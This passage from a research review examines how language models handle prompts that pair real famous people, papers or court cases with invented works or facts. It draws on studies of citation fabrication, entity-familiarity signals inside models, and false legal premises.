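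If Karpathy's name suppresses the "can't answer" features, Claude may start describing the paper before recognizing that the title is unfamiliar. By supplying an invented title, the user has also removed the hardest part of the task, because Claude doesn't have to recall a title and can base its description on the words in this one.

But the invented title might also help. In the original prompt, Karpathy's name was the only specific thing Claude could recognise or not. An unfamiliar title adds a second, which could keep the "can't answer" features active despite the name. Those features are also active when Claude questions a premise, so they may be suited to catching this sort of error. The case study doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

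No published experiment seems to have tested it by pairing named researchers with invented titles supplied by the user. A good test would use the same question about the same title four times, with Karpathy's name, Batson's, an invented researcher's and no name. It would also need real papers by Karpathy and Batson as controls.

The closest test gives the model a title without a researcher's name. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of several models, including GPT-4, produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and used exact web searches to separate the real titles from the invented ones. They then gave each title back to the model that had produced it, asking directly whether the reference existed and indirectly who wrote it. They asked the indirect question three times in separate sessions to see whether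 the answers agreed.

The models often named real papers' authors accurately but gave inconsistent lists for invented papers. In one illustration, a model attributes "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Mark Braverman and three others in one session, and to Ran Gelles and two others in another. All seven are real researchers, so the model was attaching plausible names to an invented title.

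The method detects invented references but gives little information about how often models reject them. Agrawal and colleagues scored any reply that was not a list of authors as having no overlap with the others, so a model that declined to answer three times would get the same score as one that named three different teams. Each model was also tested on titles it had generated itself, which it might be more likely to accept than titles somebody else had made up.

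A more recent benchmark, *CiteCheck* (2026), does supply invented titles. Its instructions are to replace every key phrase in a real title and add an invented proper noun, such as the name of a non-existent dataset. This method would suit hybrid probes because it makes an accidental match with a real paper unlikely. But *CiteCheck* tests whether a system can detect false citations by searching for them, so it does not measure what a model says from memory.

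An anecdote from early 2023 comes closer to pairing a real researcher with a false premise. In *ChatGPT (Feb 13 Version) is a Chinese Room*, Ling (2023) asked ChatGPT for three of Ling's own publications in *BMC Surgery*, a journal where Ling had never published. ChatGPT at first replied that it had no access to publication records. After what Ling calls "a little push", it supplied three references. Ling gives the correct references, which are to papers by other people. The false premise was that such papers existed, and ChatGPT still had to provide the titles. Ling is also not widely known, so if recognition is what suppresses refusal, persistence from the user may sometimes suppress it too.

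### Well-cited papers and forgotten ones

A model that could reliably connect real papers with their authors would be in a better position to notice an invented one. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, measured how well models do this for 9,108 real papers in eight fields, using citations as a rough guide to how often each paper appears in training data. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked for the authors. Their error score is

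$$HR_2 = \frac{H + U}{M + H + U},$$

where M is the number of authors the model names correctly, H the number it names wrongly and U the number it leaves out. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them plus a stranger, the score is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5.

For papers with no more than two citations, the average exceeded 0.98 in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third after allowing for field, year and number of authors. Papers with two citations or fewer are common, making up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample.

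The models had no web search and were told to give only a list of names, with no option to decline, so these scores do not measure how often an assistant would volunteer false authors. The models also listed too many names. For papers with a single author, they gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to pick the right team of authors from four options. It scored 79% after correction for guessing even on papers with two citations or fewer, for which it could recall almost no authors. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often has the information but fails to retrieve it. When they substituted a real collaborator of the first author into the wrong options, the score fell but stayed well above chance. Some of the model's success therefore probably came from knowing which names go together.

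This might be encouraging for hybrid probes, because a model that cannot recall who wrote a paper could still detect that the named researcher did not write it. But a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer. With an invented paper, no team is correct, and the model has to reject the only name it is given.

Models also hold some information about how well known a paper is before they begin to answer. Zhong and colleagues predicted a paper's citation count from the internal activity of two open models at the last word of the prompt. These predictions explained about 60% of the variation, against 13% for predictions from the wording of the title. An invented title should presumably look like an uncited paper on this measure, which could give a model a reason to be cautious but not to deny that the paper exists.

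Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself. Niimi requested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. The averages in the paper imply that 17 were entirely correct, 64 had some wrong details and 19 described papers that do not exist. Among the 81 that matched a real paper, similarity to the true record had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word.

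That correlation leaves out the 19 invented papers because they have no true record to compare with. It therefore shows that GPT-4.1 describes famous papers more accurately, but is weaker evidence of when the model invents one. Neither study varied the researcher's fame separately from the paper's, although a hybrid probe can pair a very famous name with a title that is absent from the training data.

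### Real names on invented papers

In one of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 was asked for papers on a method of analysing customers and invented "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with Chitturi and Raghunathan among its authors. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real marketing researchers who have published together, but GPT-4.1 gave both the wrong initials. The journal it named is real, and the title begins like that of a real paper by three other people. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same patterns as "author bricolage", in which a model recombines surnames from the right field, and "title drift", in which it nearly paraphrases a real title.

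Estimates of how often models do this vary widely. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models with rates from 14% to 95%. It also distinguishes invented papers from real papers with wrong details, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement about how serious the problem is.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of fabricated citations depends on the matching standard. The study compared 69,557 citations from ten models with three databases. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of citations failed a strict match, and 9.3% to 23.8% failed a looser one. The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Lindsey and colleagues' case study, fell from 48.8% to 19.2%. The looser figures look more realistic, because a check of 75 borderline citations found that 71 were genuine. Only 6% of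 the citations that failed the strict match bore no detectable resemblance to a known publication.

Naser's audit encouraged guessing by asking models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. Naser reports that no model produced citations without a request, and concludes that the request induces the fabrication. But the control prompts forbade citations, so they show only that the models followed instructions. The audit also left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

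Titles that three or more models cited matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model cited. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that answers about invented references change from one session to the next. When a user supplies an invented title, every model gets it from the prompt, so agreement on the title would not be evidence that the paper exists. A tester could still compare the details that each model adds.

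Many invented references end up in published work. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 false references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The second figure probably understates how many credit real researchers with papers they did not write, because Ansari put some of these in other categories, such as plausible titles or links that lead to a different paper. One such reference credits an invented 2023 paper on interpretability to "Nanda, N.", apparently Neel Nanda, who works on that subject. Another lists Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, both real AI researchers, as authors of a paper that does not exist.

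Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences and found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. One of these references credits Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, all real researchers in the field, with an invented article on AI for language learning. Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that a model wrote each false reference for the author who cited it, because authors can also copy errors from search engines and reference managers. Ansari found one such case, a false reference that had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint.

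The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence on which names appear in invented references. The researchers checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match a database, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before chatbots came into wide use. They used data up to August to estimate that there would be 146,932 invented references in the papers they covered for 2025.

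Names in the invented references were 22% less likely than names in comparable real ones to match an actual researcher's profile, so models often invent the authors along with the title. The researchers whose names did match tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable real references. This would be expected if models recall well-known names more easily, as Claude did with Karpathy's. But the real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers, which suggests that the preference for famous names is not specific to fabrication.

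## A famous person with a fact the model does not know

Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but could not recall one of his papers, and instead named somebody else's. Other models are probably often in this position, because a famous person's name appears in far more text than, say, their mother's name. Most experiments that measure the gap between recognising a name and knowing a fact use real facts, not invented ones. They are still relevant to hybrid probes, because in both cases the model recognises a name, has no answer to retrieve, and must either decline or make something up.

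### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for recognition inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. At each word the model holds a vector **x** of a few thousand numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites it as a sum:

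$$\mathbf{x} \approx a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_n\mathbf{d}_n + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each **d** is a fixed direction, each *a* is the amount of that direction present at this word, and **b** is a constant. There are many more directions than numbers in **x**. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_0 ,$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt vector and the second counts the directions in use. The penalty keeps most directions at zero for any given word, so the few that are active often have a meaning that a person can name.

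Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. A direction that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find a general signal, they picked the direction with the highest minimum score across the four categories.

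This produced one direction for known names and another for unknown ones. The unknown direction is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called *20 Angry Men*. It is also active on "The Beatles song 'Turquoise Submarine'", in effect a hybrid probe that pairs a real band with an invented song. So an unfamiliar title can trigger the unknown direction even right after a very famous name. One hand-picked example can't show how reliably this happens, and the model was only reading the phrase, not answering a question about it. But it suggests that an invented title attached to Karpathy's name might at least register as unfamiliar.

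A player can count as "known" under this definition if the model has learned the player's team and birthplace but not their date of birth. The signal indicates that the model can recall something about a name, which may not be the fact the user wants.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the vector directly, a technique called steering. They added a multiple of a chosen direction,

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d},$$

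while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown things. Adding the unknown direction made the model decline almost every time, and it also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one case it made the model fabricate an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights reduced refusals a great deal.

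Lindsey and colleagues found it easier to make Claude answer a question about an unknown person than to make it decline one about Michael Jordan. Gemma 2 2B was easier to push towards declining, so this asymmetry does not hold for every model. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they modified, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. The experiments show that the signal can control refusal, but not how strongly it does so in ordinary use.

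The signal also affects what the model retrieves. When a model completes a sentence about a player, components called attention heads copy facts about the player from the name to the point where the answer begins. These heads gave more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known direction increased it. A familiar name might therefore also help a model retrieve real details that make a fabrication more convincing.

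Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a signal that an answer was about to be wrong. They excluded the questions the model declined and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. The best direction they found in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, which is too low for a reliable detector. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that a man's condition "was not disclosed".

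### Forty-two famous athletes

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measures recognition and knowledge on the same names. The study covers four models in the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka collected 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The questions, in Polish, took the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

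Instead of searching for a particular direction, Brzezinka measured how concentrated a model's activity was just before it began to reply. The idea is that recalling something should involve fewer neurons than improvising. If *a*~i~ is the activity of neuron *i* in one layer, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The second quantity, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. Brzezinka also used a related measure based on entropy and reported whichever worked better.

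These measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every size. They separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well, so they were not just detecting that invented names look odd. They were much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Even those scores may be inflated, because choosing the best layer can produce about 0.7 by chance. A familiarity signal can show that a model has learned little about a name, but it is a poor guide to whether the person exists.

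Knowledge of the athletes followed a very different course:

| Bielik model | Familiarity AUROC, famous or invented athlete | Famous athletes fully correct, strict | Famous athletes fully correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A model got an athlete fully correct only if a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted all five of its answers. The strict grading probably understates the models' knowledge, because an answer could fail for hitting the length limit. The lenient grading allowed omissions but still penalised invented achievements of any importance. The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but, by either standard, could give very little accurate information about them.

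Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added a false honour, such as a world championship for the footballer Lewandowski, who never won one. A hybrid probe might ask which year he won it, but here the models introduced the false premise themselves, because the question contained none.

Brzezinka also tested whether internal activity could separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. The results varied between models with no clear pattern. The highest score with a reasonable number of cases was 0.93, for a trained classifier on the largest model, but that model made errors on only nine of the 42 athletes in the test. Measuring how much a model's five answers disagreed appeared to work better, at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that comparison included the obscure and invented athletes, which the models had almost no chance of getting right, so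 it partly measures familiarity again.

### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

Each of the four models gave five answers for each of the 126 athletes' names, for a total of 2,520. An automated audit found two refusals and one hedged reply. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented athlete. The familiarity signal was present in all four models, but it had almost no effect on whether they declined to answer.

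The known-answer circuit in Claude can explain a famous anchor's effect only in a model that would otherwise refuse, because the anchor would raise fabrication by switching off that refusal. The Bielik models wrote biographies of invented athletes just as readily without any anchor. Comparing hybrid and wholly invented probes in these models would probably show fabrication close to 100% on both, leaving no room to detect an effect of the anchor.

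The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not prevent them. Given the same questions, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined in all five of its answers for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 24 of the 42 invented ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not decline in all five answers for any athlete, although it also had a familiarity signal. Developers apparently have to train a model to act on the signal.

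Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), supports this. Steering Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction raised its refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered them on unknown names from 73% to 0%. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy that uses it to decide whether to abstain. A model could fail a hybrid probe because it has no such policy, or because its policy permits an answer when the anchor is familiar.

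The follow-up also tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. Brzezinka divided 1,200 real Polish people and cities into ten equal bands by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. In models trained heavily on Polish text, the signal rose with popularity, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, it separated real names from invented ones but barely varied with fame, with correlations of 0.11 or less. Further training on Polish text seems to explain the difference, since it raised one model's correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 without changing its architecture. An anchor that is famous in Poland may therefore be only faintly familiar to a model trained on little Polish text, so researchers who want famous anchors should check what information the model under test has about them.

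Across this wider range, familiarity and knowledge did rise together. Bielik 11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least viewed band and 68% of the time in the most viewed. Qwen3 14B was correct only 16% of the time even in the most viewed band, and Brzezinka describes it as confidently making up answers about lesser-known names. The gap between familiarity and knowledge is clearest for names that a model easily recognises.

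Some newer models also report recognising people who do not exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models recognised nearly all the public figures they were asked about, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also reported recognising a specific individual for 14% to 20% of the made-up control names. These self-reports may differ from the models' internal signals, but they are a reason not to assume that models will treat every wholly invented name as unfamiliar.

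### Errors that draw on the name

A model that always declined to discuss unfamiliar people would still make mistakes about familiar ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many of these mistakes are hard to catch because the model produces them the same way it produces correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might write that she was born in Portland, simply because it is a plausible city. They call this error unassociated. A model that writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, is using something it has learned, because his name and Chicago often appear together. They call this error associated. Their example of a correct completion, "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", is itself wrong, which shows how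 easily a strong association can be mistaken for a fact. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

To sort real errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention from the person's name to the words after it and measured how much the predictions changed. If P is the original set of probabilities for the next word, Q is the set after blocking and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

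$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if blocking the name leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and it grows as the predictions diverge. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

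They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B a total of 12,293 questions about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of real people. None of the questions were about cities, so the Chicago example is only an illustration. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A lower cutoff would have moved some of the unassociated errors into the associated group. The cutoff is an average, so many correct answers must also fall below it.

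Blocking attention affects associated errors more, but this is expected because the sorting rule itself uses attention. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the model's internal vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt. This disrupted correct answers and associated errors similarly, and unassociated errors much less, which is better evidence that the first two share a mechanism.

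They then tested how well five kinds of information separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC.

| Information used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
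| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The model's confidence in its answer was almost no help in detecting associated errors. Asking the same question five times and checking for agreement did little better, scoring 0.62 for both models, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. A user who repeats a question to check an answer may get the same association again.

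Training the model to decline had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors. If the result carries over to hybrid probes, teaching a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people will do little to stop it from accepting a false claim about a famous person.

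### What fame does to the error rate

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia views. For Llama, the least and most popular groups compare as follows, in percentages of all answers:

| People | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5 | 1 | 94 | 95 |
| Most popular | 52 | 14 | 34 | 48 |

Fame roughly halves the error rate but makes associated errors more common. They account for 1 of the 95 errors about the least popular people (about 1%) and 14 of the 48 about the most popular (29%). As a share of all answers, they rise from 1% to 14%.

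Suppose a detector removed every unassociated error and missed every associated one. Of 100 answers about the least popular people, six would remain, and one of those would be wrong. This one-in-six error rate is rough, because it depends on a figure rounded to 1%. Of 100 answers about the most popular people, 66 would remain and 14 would be wrong, or about one in five. Answers about famous people would therefore lose their large advantage in reliability, although many more of them would get through.

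The figures do not show whether naming a famous person raises or lowers fabrication on a hybrid probe. Every question had a true answer, and fame reduced errors largely by making the model more likely to know it, which cannot happen with an invented novel or prize. Llama and Mistral were also completing sentences and had not been trained to decline questions, as assistants are, so they gave no refusals that fame could have affected.

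### Associations without a famous person

Famous people differ from obscure ones in many ways, so these comparisons cannot prove that associations make errors hard to detect. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this by creating the associations. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was random. The surname therefore gives no information about an attribute at ρ = 0 and nearly always predicts it at ρ = 0.9.

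Wang and colleagues trained small language models on these profiles. As ρ rose, standard error-detection methods got worse. The models also became less likely to decline questions about people they had never seen, even after training on examples in which "I don't know" was the right answer. This held at every size they tested, from 100 million to a billion parameters. Since they varied only the strength of the association, the results are good evidence that it caused both problems.

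In the refusal test, only the people's surnames were familiar to the models. A model can therefore make an associated error about a person it doesn't recognise. Wang and colleagues mention surnames ending in "kov", which often go with Russian birthplaces. A model can make an obvious guess about a wholly invented person with such a surname, as the models that Lu and colleagues tested could about invented landmarks. Researchers who compare invented people with a famous anchor should choose names that don't hint at the answer.

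To look for the same effect in larger models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}} .$$

Where this overlap was larger, models including GPT-5 gave more confident and more consistent answers. That alone proves little, because answers with a large overlap may also be right more often. The stronger evidence is that most methods could barely separate GPT-OSS 20B's and Qwen3 30B's right answers from their wrong ones in the group with the largest overlap.

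### Choosing between two scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that models make fewer errors when the wrong answer is more famous than the right one, which suggests that fame doesn't simply pull them towards well-known names. The paper used 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fits two similar scientists and a final fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein.

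Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini, which had helped to write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight settings.

Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, for example whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered both questions correctly in 53% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. A model can evidently recall a fact when asked about it directly and still not use it when a longer question depends on it. Similarly, a model that could list Everett's novels might still accept *The Rainmakers*.

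Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning had an error rate of 8.2% in these cases and 13.5% otherwise, while Claude with less reasoning had rates of 17.4% and 34.2%. Errors were also less common in every setting when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%.

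Their explanation is that models follow associations tied to a particular relation, such as the one between Einstein and the Nobel Prize, and not a general preference for famous names. In simplified form, their theory gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} ,$$

where each π is the frequency in training text of the pairing that leads to that answer. A scientist can be famous without being strongly linked to the award or university in the question. But the derivation assumes that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates, although every question contains a fact meant to do just that. Hu and colleagues also could not measure these frequencies, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

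A simpler explanation for the effect of fame is that models know more about famous people. The final fact rules out the wrong scientist, so a model is more likely to know it if that scientist is famous. Answers to the separate questions fit this explanation. When a model got just one of these questions wrong, it was more likely to choose the wrong scientist if it had missed the fact that ruled that person out. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rates were 46% when it missed that fact and 32% when it missed the other. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings.

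If this explanation is right, asking about a famous person could reduce fabrication, because a model that knows a person's career well can more easily reject a false addition to it. The advantage should be greatest for complete lists, such as the Nobel laureates, since a model can learn that Witten is not on the list.

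## A real court case or statute with content it does not have

Law has many complete lists, such as the dissenting judges recorded in a published decision and the numbered articles of a statute. How well models use these lists to reject false additions also matters outside research, because people who consult a chatbot instead of a lawyer may not realise that their question contains a mistake.

### A dissent that nobody wrote

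In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the majority, but ChatGPT once produced a dissent in her name. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues mention this episode in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which set out to measure how common AI errors in law were when the main evidence had been anecdotes like this one.

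A question about Ginsburg's dissent contains a mismatched pair, like the question that credits *Dandelion Wine* to Percival Everett. A model can describe the real ending of Bradbury's book, but Ginsburg's dissent does not exist, so a model that goes along with the question has to make up her reasoning.

Dahl and colleagues asked four models two kinds of question with false premises. One asked about a real judge's dissent in a real case, though the judge had not written one. The other asked what year the Supreme Court overruled one of its decisions, though the Court had never overruled it. This is a hybrid probe because the case is real and the overruling is invented. They asked each question about 1,000 cases and counted any reply that supplied the dissent or the year as a failure. Every other reply passed, so the scores don't separate abstention from premise rejection.

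The same models also had to say whether cases exist, some of them real and others invented, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. The table gives the percentage of wrong replies for Supreme Court cases.

| Model | Denied a real case | Accepted an invented case | Accepted a false dissent | Accepted a false overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 | 66.1 | 33.8 | 82.1 |
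| PaLM 2 | 5.4 | 17.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

These models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the comparisons between columns are still useful. GPT-4's results look like strong evidence that a real anchor raises fabrication, but GPT-3.5's results point the other way. GPT-4 never accepted an invented Supreme Court case but accepted more than two-thirds of the false dissents by real justices, while GPT-3.5 accepted invented cases about twice as often as false dissents. The contrast was just as clear for the federal appeals courts, where GPT-4 accepted 3.4% of invented cases and 84.2% of false dissents, and GPT-3.5 accepted 79.9% and 40.8%.

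Those columns differ in the wording of the questions as well as in the anchor. The questions about invented cases ask whether something exists, while the questions about dissents assume it does and ask for details. The same difference in wording produced a wide gap for GPT-OSS 20B in Jung and Gonen's test, and it may explain GPT-4's gap. To isolate the effect of the anchor, Dahl and colleagues would also have needed to ask about a dissent in *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*.

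### Llama 2 and the judges who did not exist

Llama 2 appears to be by far the most careful of the four models, but when asked about a false dissent, it often replied that the case or the judge did not exist, which is wrongful denial. Dahl and colleagues recorded these replies as successful rejections, reasoning that their other tests already penalise the error.

Llama 2 denied the existence of 30.3% of real Supreme Court cases, and of all of them when the prompt began with three worked examples. It also gave a wrong answer for 97.2% of the 279 decisions that the Supreme Court had overruled. Its near-perfect score on false overrulings is therefore poor evidence that it knew which decisions still stood.

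Wrongful denial may not account for all of Llama 2's passes. Without worked examples, it said that about 70% of the real Supreme Court cases existed when asked directly, but it passed every false-dissent question about that court. Either the mention of a dissent made it more likely to deny that the case existed, or some of its replies correctly rejected the false dissent. Dahl and colleagues don't say how many replies were of each kind. Scoring denial of the judge, denial of the dissent and abstention separately would show this.

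The paper describes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 as tending to deny that any case exists, real or invented. That seems too harsh for the results from prompts without worked examples. There, GPT-4 accepted about 80% of real Supreme Court cases and none of the invented ones, which a model that simply preferred to say "no" could not do. But it may have relied on how the names looked, since the real cases went back to 1794 and a company called SolarFlare Technologies would stand out among them.

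### Knowing who sat on the case

A closed inventory is of little use if the model has not learned its contents. Asked who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 named the wrong justice 79.9% of the time. A model that can't name the author of the majority opinion is unlikely to identify who dissented. Some models also named particular justices too often. Llama 2 did this with Joseph Story, and PaLM 2 with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions.

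In questions about real facts, most of the models made far fewer errors about the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions, which Dahl and colleagues identified from the network of citations between cases. They do not break down the false-dissent results by prominence. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all false dissents in both the appeals courts and the better-known Supreme Court, but both GPT models accepted more in the appeals courts. The GPT results hint that fame by itself does not make models more likely to accept a false dissent, since that would have produced higher rates for the Supreme Court.

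Dahl and colleagues present the acceptance of false premises as a conflict between following the prompt and stating the facts, both of which people want from a model. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a brief wants the model to stick to the brief, even if the brief is wrong. But sticking to the prompt is harmful when someone asks for the reasoning in a dissent that does not exist. Dahl and colleagues suggest that people who represent themselves in court have a greater need for a model that corrects them, while experienced lawyers may be better able to spot a false premise on their own.

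### Evidence from newer models

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites the 2024 figures on legal fabrication but adds that models have since improved "by leaps and bounds". It predicts that the most worrying and probably most likely outcome for people without lawyers is that a model will accept their mistaken legal premises and build on them. This is a judgement about how such people ask questions, and the paper includes no new measurement to support it.

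*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example of a related mistake by a newer model. A court had cited page 364 of an earlier decision, about bonds for a Trump casino, for its remark that statements must be read in context. The researchers changed the page number to 371, where the decision discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City, and asked GPT-5 whether the citation was correct. GPT-5 accepted it and said that the page "explicitly says" that a misrepresentation must be considered in its context, although the page contains no such sentence.

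This is another mismatched pair, and it is more troubling than a false answer from memory because GPT-5 apparently had the page's text in its prompt. It may have written a sentence that fit the case instead of checking the page. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 makes this mistake.

A model can also mislead a user by citing a real provision that does not apply to their case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A model that answers "yes" and cites the 30-day rule describes a real provision correctly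 but gives this user the wrong deadline.

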